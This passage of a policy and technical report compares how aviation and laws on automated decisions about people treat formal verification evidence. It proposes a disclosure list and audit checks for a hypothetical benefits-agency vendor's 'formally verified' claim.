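The proof would also depend on the assumption that messages arrive within one step, which the engineers would need to justify from the design of the data link. They would also need evidence for the tool itself. NASA notes that formal verification tools had rarely gone through aviation's qualification procedure, and it funded a study from 2014 to 2016 to find out whether they could. Engineers can reduce the work of qualifying a tool by having a small, separate program check its proofs, as with the certificates for the benefits model.

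Brown and colleagues write that testing "will always remain mandatory" and is the primary means of verifying the executable. The tests follow the requirements and include both normal and abnormal inputs. For the invented requirement, testers could switch channels repeatedly on the real hardware, disconnect the data link during a handover, or send values outside the permitted range. Disconnecting the link would be especially useful because it breaks an assumption of the proof.

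### Neural networks in aircraft

Structural coverage does not show that a neural network has been tested thoroughly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics company Collins Aerospace examined the use of formal methods on a neural network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises their 2023 report, which showed how these methods, together with statistical techniques, can provide evidence about the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and about the quality of its data.

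Bearings are a favourable case because engineers know some of the properties a correct answer should have. They might require, for example, that more severe wear never increases the predicted remaining life. The agency has few such requirements for a score that predicts which claims deserve an officer's attention. Even for the bearings, EASA concluded that the tools needed further development to scale to machine learning, particularly for models with many inputs. The tools have become much faster since 2023, but in the 2026 competition the best tool still left many instances undecided for some sets of networks.

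A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been working since 2019 on rules for machine learning in aviation. Its main document, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, went out for comment as a draft in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). An older EUROCAE page gave a publication target of December 2025, while the committee's slides gave June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The document was still a draft in early December 2026, when EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed a new target of 31 December 2026 and a group meeting on 7 December.

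The first edition will exclude the most critical uses. Aviation assigns software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the draft covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA also excludes levels A and B from its first approvals, and accepts only networks trained in advance on labelled examples.

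The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they install. It wants requirements and evidence for properties of the installed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to changes in the input and whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs.

The draft addresses differences between the trained network and the installed one. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the developer must show that the trained model keeps its performance when transferred to the aircraft's systems, and can check this only after the parts are put together. EASA's guidance also expects developers to document any conversion of the model and show that it does no harm. If the computing platform changes, they must determine which evidence to renew. Under the same rules, a benefits vendor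 that verifies an ONNX file and then runs a 16-bit version of the network would have to account for the difference.

One neural network has already gone part of the way through the American process. Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow it. Collins and the FAA chose this function for a trial because it is low-risk (level D). Collins described the network, the conditions it was meant for, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved a document that specifies what evidence would show compliance. This approval does not show that the same evidence would be enough for a network that flies the aircraft.

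### The EU AI Act

EASA has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation that respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. The European rules for decisions about people come from the same Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA published the proposal in November 2025 and that comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

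The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that helps public authorities decide who is entitled to essential benefits as high-risk. It does the same for most systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The Act does not cover software that only executes rules written by people, but it would probably cover the scoring network in the benefits system.

The provider, here the vendor, must supply most of the evidence. Before putting the system on the market, it must prepare technical documentation that identifies the version and describes the data, testing procedures, accuracy measures and human oversight arrangements. Annex IV of the Act also requires the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and dated and signed test reports. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must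 declare the accuracy in its instructions to users.

A vendor that relied on a proof to show robustness would therefore have good reason to include the proof's assumptions in this file. But the Act does not require a formal model or formula, or specify whether the verifier must be sound. Technical standards could add such details. The authorities receive the file on request, but the benefits agency and its claimants do not receive it automatically. The agency does receive the instructions for use, which must cover known circumstances that may affect accuracy. A careful vendor might mention the 30-day assumption there, but another might consider it a staffing matter and leave it out.

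For most high-risk systems that decide about people, including benefits and hiring systems, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. No outside body has to examine the proof before the agency starts using the software. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The provider must also collect data on the system's performance in use and report serious incidents, which gives it some responsibility for the persistence premise.

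As adopted, the Act would have applied these duties from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this type. The duties did not yet apply at that time, so authorities had not shown through enforcement how they would treat a proof.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires much narrower evidence. An employer may use an automated tool to screen job candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and divides each rate by the highest one. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores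 above the median.

This is the same kind of ratio as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply. The required calculation also does not separate full-time from part-time jobs or cover age, so it would have missed several problems the Barcelona audit found.

A proof of demographic parity cannot replace the audit, because the city's rules require the auditor to use historical data, or test data if there is not enough historical data. The audit would not reveal the proof's assumptions, but it could provide evidence against them. If a vendor had proved a ratio of at least 0.9 for its population model and the audit of real applicants found 0.7, the vendor would have to explain the difference. In some cases, however, an employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data, and their applicants may differ from its own.

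Enforcement of the law, which began in July 2023, has been weak. Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society checked 391 employers' websites in early 2024 and found 18 audit reports. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. A missing report is therefore poor evidence that an employer uses no such tool.

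### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 law on AI, as signed, addresses discrimination in important decisions, including decisions about jobs, loans, housing and essential government services. Developers must give the organisations that use their systems a description of the training data, the known limitations and how they evaluated performance. Those organisations must assess the system's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

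A vendor that knows its proof fails when officers miss the 30-day limit should arguably disclose this as a known limitation. But Colorado's law does not mention formal models or properties, so a vendor could describe its evaluation only as "formal verification." Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate replacing it. Anyone who relies on the duties in Colorado or the EU needs to check which version is in force.

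California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and gave businesses already using it for significant decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover private businesses, such as lenders and employers, but not public benefits agencies. People have a right to notice before a business uses the technology, and can ask how it reached a decision about them. The business must also write a risk assessment that describes the system's logic, including any assumptions or limitations. The regulator can ask to see the assessment, but the people affected have no general right to it. As of early December 2026, the deadline had not passed, so there was no enforcement of these duties to study.

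The California rules define human involvement more precisely than the benefits vendor did. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An officer whose screen hides late documents would not meet this standard, even if clicking the button made the label *decided* true. The definition would be a useful starting point for writing the property, although most of it concerns what officers know and do, which a formal model cannot establish.

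Separate California rules on employment discrimination, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The rules also allow evidence of bias testing, or the lack of such testing, to count in a discrimination case, along with how recent and broad the testing was. An employer might offer a fairness proof as such evidence. The other side could then question the proof's scope, and therefore its population model, but only after someone had sued.

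### The six premises in both traditions

The aviation column in this table covers conventional software with written requirements, except where it mentions learned models.

| Premise | Aviation | Laws on decisions about people |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The developer justifies assumptions and looks for missing requirements and unintended data flows | The AI Act asks for a description of the design and its assumptions; the New York audit examines only results |
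| Property | A review or analysis shows that the formal statement is conservative | No law asks for the formula; New York prescribes a statistic, and California defines human involvement |
| Tools | The method must be sound, and the developer generally has to qualify the tool | No specific rule for verification tools |
| Running system | Properties of the source code must carry over to the executable, and tests remain mandatory | The AI Act asks for versions and signed test reports; New York's audit can use real decisions |
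| Assumed data | The developer justifies limits on inputs and, for learned models, shows that the data suit the intended conditions | The AI Act requires suitable and sufficiently representative data; New York sometimes accepts other employers' data |
| Persistence | Changes to software or hardware lead to a new assessment of the affected evidence | The AI Act requires monitoring and reassessment; New York and Colorado require yearly reviews |

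The aviation rules are strongest on the premises about the property and the tools, where the laws on automated decisions contain almost nothing specific to proofs. New York's law has one advantage over the AI Act and the aviation rules in that it makes some results public. Aircraft manufacturers normally show their certification evidence to the authority, not to passengers.

### Whether aviation is a fair guide

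A benefits agency could object that aviation has an easier task. Engineers, manufacturers and authorities have spent decades agreeing on what flight software should do, whereas people disagree about what counts as a fair decision. Claimants also change how they fill in a form when they learn what triggers a review, while the physics of flight stays the same when an airline publishes its procedures.

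Aviation's experience with learned systems supports part of this objection. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the existing standards assume explicit requirements, whereas a learned model's intended behaviour emerges from its training data. Without agreed requirements, the authorities limited the first approvals to less critical functions and to models that do not change after installation, rather than simply applying DO-333 to neural networks. That caution is a better precedent for the benefits system's scoring network than the rules for proofs.

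The payment workflow is much more like ordinary flight software, because legislation or agency policy can state who may suspend a payment and what must happen first. In the Australian case, the law on cancelling payments was written down, and the failure came from software and practice that no longer matched it. A rule that every formal statement must be a conservative version of the legal requirement would apply to the payment workflow without agreement on what fairness means.

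The agency's environment is less predictable, which is a reason to ask for assumptions about it, though it also makes them harder to justify. An engineer can support a limit on sensor values with measurements and physics that will still apply next year, while the agency's evidence that officers review files within 30 days could be out of date after one resignation. EASA lists monitoring and change management among the evidence that AI systems need, and wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system.

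That principle is difficult to transfer because aviation's levels depend on how bad a single failure could be. One wrongful suspension of benefits is far less serious than a crash, but a fault in a benefits system can repeat across hundreds of households before anyone notices, as it did in Australia. An agency that graded its software only by the harm to one household would require too little evidence.

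The largest difference is who checks the evidence. An airliner cannot enter service until an authority approves it, so the manufacturer must first answer the authority's questions about a proof. The benefits vendor, however, can assess its own system under the AI Act. New York's experience shows how little may happen when a regulator relies on employers to decide whether a law applies to them. A standard equivalent to DO-333 would have little effect on the vendor unless someone with the power to refuse the system read the evidence.

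## What to require before accepting a verification claim

The benefits agency can refuse to buy a system, so it can make evidence a condition of the contract even where no law requires it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that governments use their purchasing power in this way for advanced AI, with the strictest requirements in high-stakes areas. The evidence the agency should ask for follows from the six premises.

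### Precedents

The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do), already publish much of this evidence. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proofs' assumptions in plain language. On Arm processors, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as specified, and that devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. For one part of the memory model, the developers say that users have to trust them to have found all the necessary conditions.

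Such a list shows users where to expect faults. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the developers completed the main proof in 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code. The Foundation's *seL4 Trademark Guidelines* let a company mention the verification in connection with its product only if the product runs a verified configuration. A similar clause in the agency's contract would stop the vendor from calling version 4.3 "verified" when the proof covers only version 4.2.

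ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, has binding rules for proofs submitted for a security certificate and written in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. Under its *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021), developers must name the version and libraries they used, list their axioms and leave no step unproved. Evaluators look up known critical bugs in that version, print every unproved statement behind the main theorems, and recheck the compiled proofs with a separate program. If that program finds an inconsistency, the affected part of the evaluation fails.

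Several research proposals cover other parts of the list. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) derived 43 requirements from 74 studies. At least three-quarters of the 128 practitioners who rated the requirements agreed with 41 of them. The requirements include a defined scope with justified exclusions, data that cover the relevant groups, and reassessment after changes. Practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, that auditors should identify components from outside suppliers and state how limited access to those components restricts the conclusion. Nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

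*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) ties each piece of evidence to a hash of the exact version it concerns, and lists the kinds of change that invalidate the evidence. *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (2026) recommends recording every assumption with its subject, scope, date and responsible party, so that people can find the affected conclusions if an assumption fails. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) propose that a person approve a "Verification Contract", a list of what the verifier must demonstrate, before AI agents write the software.

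### The disclosure list

In the last column, "standard" means ANSSI's rules or the aviation supplement DO-333, and "proposal" means the research papers and seL4's practice. "Inferred" items follow from the premise alone.

| Premise | The developer provides | The auditor checks | If it is missing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The formula, its definitions and the claim in plain words | Whether the formula rejects known bad designs | Nobody can tell what the proof is about | Standard |
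| Property | Failed proofs and every later change to the formula or assumptions | The dated history of the specification files | The vendor may have weakened the formula until the proof succeeded | Inferred |
| Abstraction | What the model omits and why each omission is safe | Whether records of finished cases fit the model | The result covers only the model | Proposal; the safety argument is inferred |
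| Tools | Tool versions, axioms and a certificate that others can recheck | The certificate, with an independent checker, and lists of known bugs | The agency has only the vendor's word for the result | Standard |
| Running system | Verified and unverified components, bounds and undecided cases | The list against the installed files | Anything unlisted counts as unverified | Proposal |
| Running system | A hash of the installed version, its settings, number format and order of operations | The hash, and the same claims run through both versions | The proof may concern a different program | Proposal for the version; inferred for the arithmetic |
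| Assumed data | Data sources, dates, and counts for each group and each estimated transition | The bounds, recalculated from the counts | The agency disregards the stated probability | Proposal for groups; inferred for transitions |
| Assumed data | Each assumption with evidence, a date and an owner | The evidence, and whether the owner knows about the duty | The assumption becomes an open condition of the claim | Standard for the evidence; proposal for the owner |
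| Persistence | Monitors, an expiry date and the events that require a new check | A test alarm and the log of changes | The claim applies only to the day of the check | Proposal |

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for zero-knowledge proofs, counts theorem statements as part of the trusted base, so somebody has to read them, and the evidence must be readable. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of one verification tool, auditors work with structured safety cases rather than raw verifier output, and linking the two still takes considerable expert effort. The tool in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) helps by displaying every goal it proved, so a person can trace each one to a requirement.

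Assumptions can also contradict one another, which makes a proof that relies on them worthless. ANSSI therefore makes developers present at least one example, however trivial, in which all their assumptions are true. That rule is too weak for the benefits system. Suppose the vendor assumes that officers decide every flagged claim within 30 days, and also that no officer opens a file until the tax office has confirmed the income, which takes at least 45 days. No flagged claim can satisfy both assumptions, but a claim that the system pays at once satisfies both trivially, so the vendor could submit that as its example. The agency should ask for an example with a flagged claim that ends in suspension.

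An agency can sometimes negotiate a higher bound. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs of open-source libraries, described earlier, cover inputs under 64 MB. *Pre-QED* (2026) explains that this figure is a setting in the specification, which the developers can raise before repeating the proof. An agency that reads nightly files of 90 MB could ask them to do so.

The agency needs to know how many proofs the vendor attempted, including any that were undecided. A vendor might advertise proofs that its system never flags claims from 31 groups of low-income households. If the vendor attempted the proof for 40 groups, found violations in three and could not decide six, the agency should know about those nine groups as well.

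These standards and proposals offer no direct precedent for disclosing failed proofs, though Sion and April's contract would prevent the most obvious abuse by settling the claims first. A vendor may fear that disclosing its failures will make it look worse than a competitor that reports none. The agency can reduce that fear by asking every bidder for the dated files and treating a failed proof as useful information. In the benefits system, the first failed proof revealed the rule that suspends payments after 30 days.

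### The benefits agency's file

Suppose the vendor fills in the list for its claim that the system is "formally verified" and that no household loses payment without human review. The entries are invented.

| Item | Vendor's entry | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Property | ¬(suspended ∨ reduced) W decided, where *decided* means that a named officer has signed a decision | The formula rejects three of the four bad designs; only an assumption excludes a file that waits forever |
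| Failed proofs | The first proof failed because of the 30-day rule, so the vendor assumed that officers decide in time | The file history agrees |
| Omissions | The scoring rule, because the model allows any score; disability claims | Leaving out the scoring rule only adds runs, so it is safe; leaving out disability claims limits the result to housing claims. In 300,000 finished housing claims, no step is missing from the model |
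| Tools | Version of the model checker, and a certificate | A second checker accepts the certificate |
| Components | Workflow verified for runs of any length; scoring network, data join and officers' screen unverified | None of the unverified parts can suspend a payment except through the workflow |
| Version | Hash of version 4.2 and its settings file; the workflow does no rounding | The installed files match |
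| Data | 400 flags among 20,000 legitimate claims; no errors in 60 reviews; no counts per group | The upper bound on wrongful suspensions is about 0.11 per cent, above the vendor's limit of 0.1 |
| Assumptions | Officers decide flagged claims within 30 days (owner: head of the claims office); no other program can change payment records and no household has two open claims (owner: database manager) | Officers decided all of 200 recent files on time; access permissions and a test claim confirm the other two |
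| Monitoring | An alarm for any suspension without a decision; expiry after 12 months | A test alarm reached the duty manager |

This evidence does not support the vendor's sentence. A household can wait up to 30 days for its first payment while its file is flagged, and most people would say that it has lost money. An officer can also sign a decision without reading the file. The evidence supports a narrower statement:

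> Version 4.2 of the claims system does not suspend or reduce payment on a housing claim before a named officer signs a decision, provided that officers decide every flagged claim within 30 days, no other program can change the payment records, and no household has two open claims. This statement is valid for 12 months or until a listed change.

The 30-day condition matters most. Even if none of 200 files shows a delay, the true rate of late decisions could, by the zero-event rule, be as high as about 1.5 per cent. If the system flags 5,000 housing claims a year, it could suspend up to 75 of them with no officer involved.

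The agency should therefore reject the original sentence and accept the narrower one with limits. It can let the system run on housing claims, set an alarm for day 25, and give the vendor a date by which to remove the automatic suspension rule. Once the rule is gone, the vendor can prove the formula without assuming that officers are on time, and the agency can accept the statement without that condition. The claims office should still have to meet the deadline, since the formula alone does not require a decision. If the vendor refuses to remove the rule, the agency should reject the system, because every staffing shortage would harm households.

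The agency should decide separately whether to accept the claim about wrongful suspensions. The records neither support nor refute the limit of 0.1 per cent, so the agency should not accept the claim until auditors have examined more reviews, by more officers and with counts for each group.

An auditor should reject a claim if the property is missing, if nobody can recheck the proof, if the installed version differs from the verified one in a way that could affect the property, or if a violation occurs within the claimed scope. If a gap can be written into the claim as a condition or an exclusion, the auditor can accept the claim with that limit, as long as the agency can accept the result. Sion and April propose a similar report, which marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified and leaves the final decision to a person. They avoid a single trust score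 because there is no empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence. For the same reason, auditors who add up their doubts about the six premises should publish the separate figures next to the total.

### What auditors can see

How much of the list an auditor can check depends on their access to the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes three levels. An outside regulator typically has black-box access, and sees only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour. White-box access includes the model's weights, training data and development process. An organisation that uses another company's model, like the benefits agency, typically has grey-box access, which falls between the two.

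| Question | Queries only | Documents and records | Model and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the formula match the claim? | Cannot tell | Read the formula and its definitions | Test the formula on bad designs |
| Does the model include every real step? | May reveal a missing step | Replay finished cases | Compare the model with the program |
| Is the proof valid? | Cannot tell | Read the tool's report | Recheck the certificate |
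| Is the verified version in use? | Compare some answers | Compare past decisions | Compare hashes |
| Do officers decide within 30 days? | Cannot tell | Check dates in the case files | Cannot tell |

Even complete access to the code does not answer the last question. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that no single actor sees everything, because a company's own staff have the deepest technical access but outsiders often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. In the benefits example, the vendor has the code and the agency has the case files, so an auditor needs both to cooperate.

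Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, argue for query access because it protects proprietary code, costs relatively little, and still works after the developer changes the algorithm. They acknowledge that it cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They also argue that the system's answers show exactly how it would behave in practice, but this is true only if the provider cannot recognise audit queries or does not treat them differently.

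Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how easily a provider could cheat. Suppose the true difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions is d, the auditor allows a difference of ε, and the smaller group accounts for n of the queries. Changing one answer reduces the measured difference by at most 1/n, so the provider has to change at least

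(d − ε) × n

answers, rounded up. In an audit with 200 queries for each group, hiding an excess of 0.01 takes two changed answers. If the smaller group has only 40 of the 400 queries, one is enough.

An auditor can include some queries whose true answers it already knows and check the provider's answers against them. But if the provider changes only two of 400 answers, 20 such queries would expose the cheating only about 10 per cent of the time, even if the provider could not recognise them. Godinot and colleagues propose that the provider answer a much larger set of queries, from which the auditor reads a chosen subset using a cryptographic method that hides the choice. Because the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to falsify many more of them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes comparing the answers with what the auditor already expects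 of an honest system.

An auditor can use a verified model to predict the system's decisions with unusual precision. Instead of sending test claims, the auditor can run last month's real claims through the verified scoring network and compare the results with the decisions the agency recorded. The vendor could not have prepared for the sample, because the auditor chose it after those decisions were made.

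Access to a system's scores as well as its decisions does not always settle whether the system is fair. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested audits that continue until the evidence is strong enough or the queries run out. Access to scores could greatly reduce the number of queries needed to audit demographic parity. When the disparity was close to the permitted limit, however, scores helped little and many audits ended without a conclusion. If the agency has the decision model and a population model it trusts, a proof can settle such a borderline case for the modelled population.

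### Levels of assurance and validity periods

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
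| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

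In January 2026 they thought the lowest level could be achieved immediately and the next one by the middle of the year. They thought the two highest might become possible in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon.

The levels describe how far an auditor has to trust the company, and it is useful to think about a proof in the same way. Even in an audit that lasts a few days, an auditor who rechecks a certificate does not have to trust the vendor about the tools. Confirming that the proof applies to the system in use takes more access. In the proposal, auditors begin at level 2 to verify that the system they examined is the deployed one. A vendor's safety claim could therefore deserve only limited assurance even if its proof has been fully checked.

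None of the levels has a fixed validity period. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate state the conditions it depends on, and that it either expire on a set date or lose its status automatically when one of those conditions changes. They would check what changes faster more often: an organisation's governance yearly or half-yearly, releases and incidents after each one, and a system's configuration and behaviour continuously.

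They note that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new certificate. For a proof, a strict rule is practical. Any change to a file the proof depends on invalidates the result until the vendor reruns the verifier, which takes minutes for a small workflow. The benefits agency could compare hashes every night, review the officers' delays every week, and recheck the formula whenever the law changes. The 12-month expiry date would then catch changes that nobody had thought to list.

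### Objections to disclosure

**Trade secrets.** A vendor may object that disclosure could let competitors copy its system. The formula, the assumptions and the evidence about staffing reveal almost nothing about how the system scores a claim, and the rule on who may suspend a payment comes from the law or the agency, not the vendor. Disclosing the network's weights and training data is a more serious concern. Cen and Alur point out that California's privacy law expressly protects trade secrets in risk assessments, and Lafargue and colleagues cite researchers who consider full access to models often unrealistic.

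Confidential inspection can protect these parts. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean rooms", isolated environments that companies already use to examine each other's data before a merger. They also describe auditors working on monitored computers at the company's offices. The auditor of the benefits system could bring a proof checker to the vendor's premises and leave with only the result. Secure hardware can protect both the model and the auditor's tests, but it requires trust in the manufacturer, and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried one such system only on small models outside normal service. Zero-knowledge proofs need the provider's cooperation and can take a lot of computing power, and several published schemes were vulnerable to a company that knew the audit data in advance.

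If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For the benefits agency, that means treating the premise as unsupported, though the refusal does not prove that the system is unsafe.

**Cost to small developers.** Even at the lowest estimate, an assurance audit could cost more than a small agency's whole system. Much of the disclosure list is cheaper to provide because verification tools can produce the certificate, version numbers and list of axioms automatically. Replaying cases, checking assumptions and running monitors cost more. Documentation also takes time, and Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard it as optional. Auditors can share some of the work. Under ANSSI's rules, for example, evaluators who review an entire library can reuse the result in later evaluations.

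The agency can also require more evidence when the stakes are higher. For software that sends reminder letters, it might ask only for the property, the version, the assumptions and an expiry date. Software that can stop payments needs the full list, however small the developer, because one fault can affect hundreds of households. A developer that cannot afford the full list can still submit test results without calling the software "verified".

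Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards can turn audits into a formality, while loose ones let companies shop for a lenient auditor. The disclosure list could also become a formality, because a vendor could write a plausible sentence in every row, just as a trivial example can satisfy ANSSI's rule on contradictory assumptions. The best protection is an auditor who tries to make each entry fail, for instance by giving the vendor's checker the seven-state model, which violates the property, or by trying to change a test payment from another program.

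Sion and April's experiment gives some support for using an independent checker. They planted 46 faults in three programs and compared tests written by the AI that built each program with tests written by a verifier that had not seen its work. The independent verifier found more of the faults, though in rare cases its tests required the wrong behaviour. Using a model from a different company brought no further improvement. The experiment did not test the contract or the report.

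Publishing a list of unverified components can help attackers find weak points, and publishing the flagging threshold can help dishonest claimants avoid being flagged. seL4's developers publish their assumptions anyway, so that people who build on the kernel know which parts they have to protect. The benefits agency can split its file into public and confidential parts. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's leaders and sometimes to regulators, and giving the public a summary whose fairness the auditor has confirmed. The confidential part could contain the flagging threshold, access permissions and any unrepaired faults. The auditor should also keep its test cases secret from the vendor, so that the vendor can't tailor the system to them. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam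 advertisements and deleted the advertisements those searches would find.

The public summary should include the narrower statement with all its conditions, the version, the expiry date and the level of assurance. The vendor might prefer to keep the 30-day condition confidential because it is embarrassing, but it gives an attacker no useful information, and a household whose file has waited 28 days has good reason to know about it.
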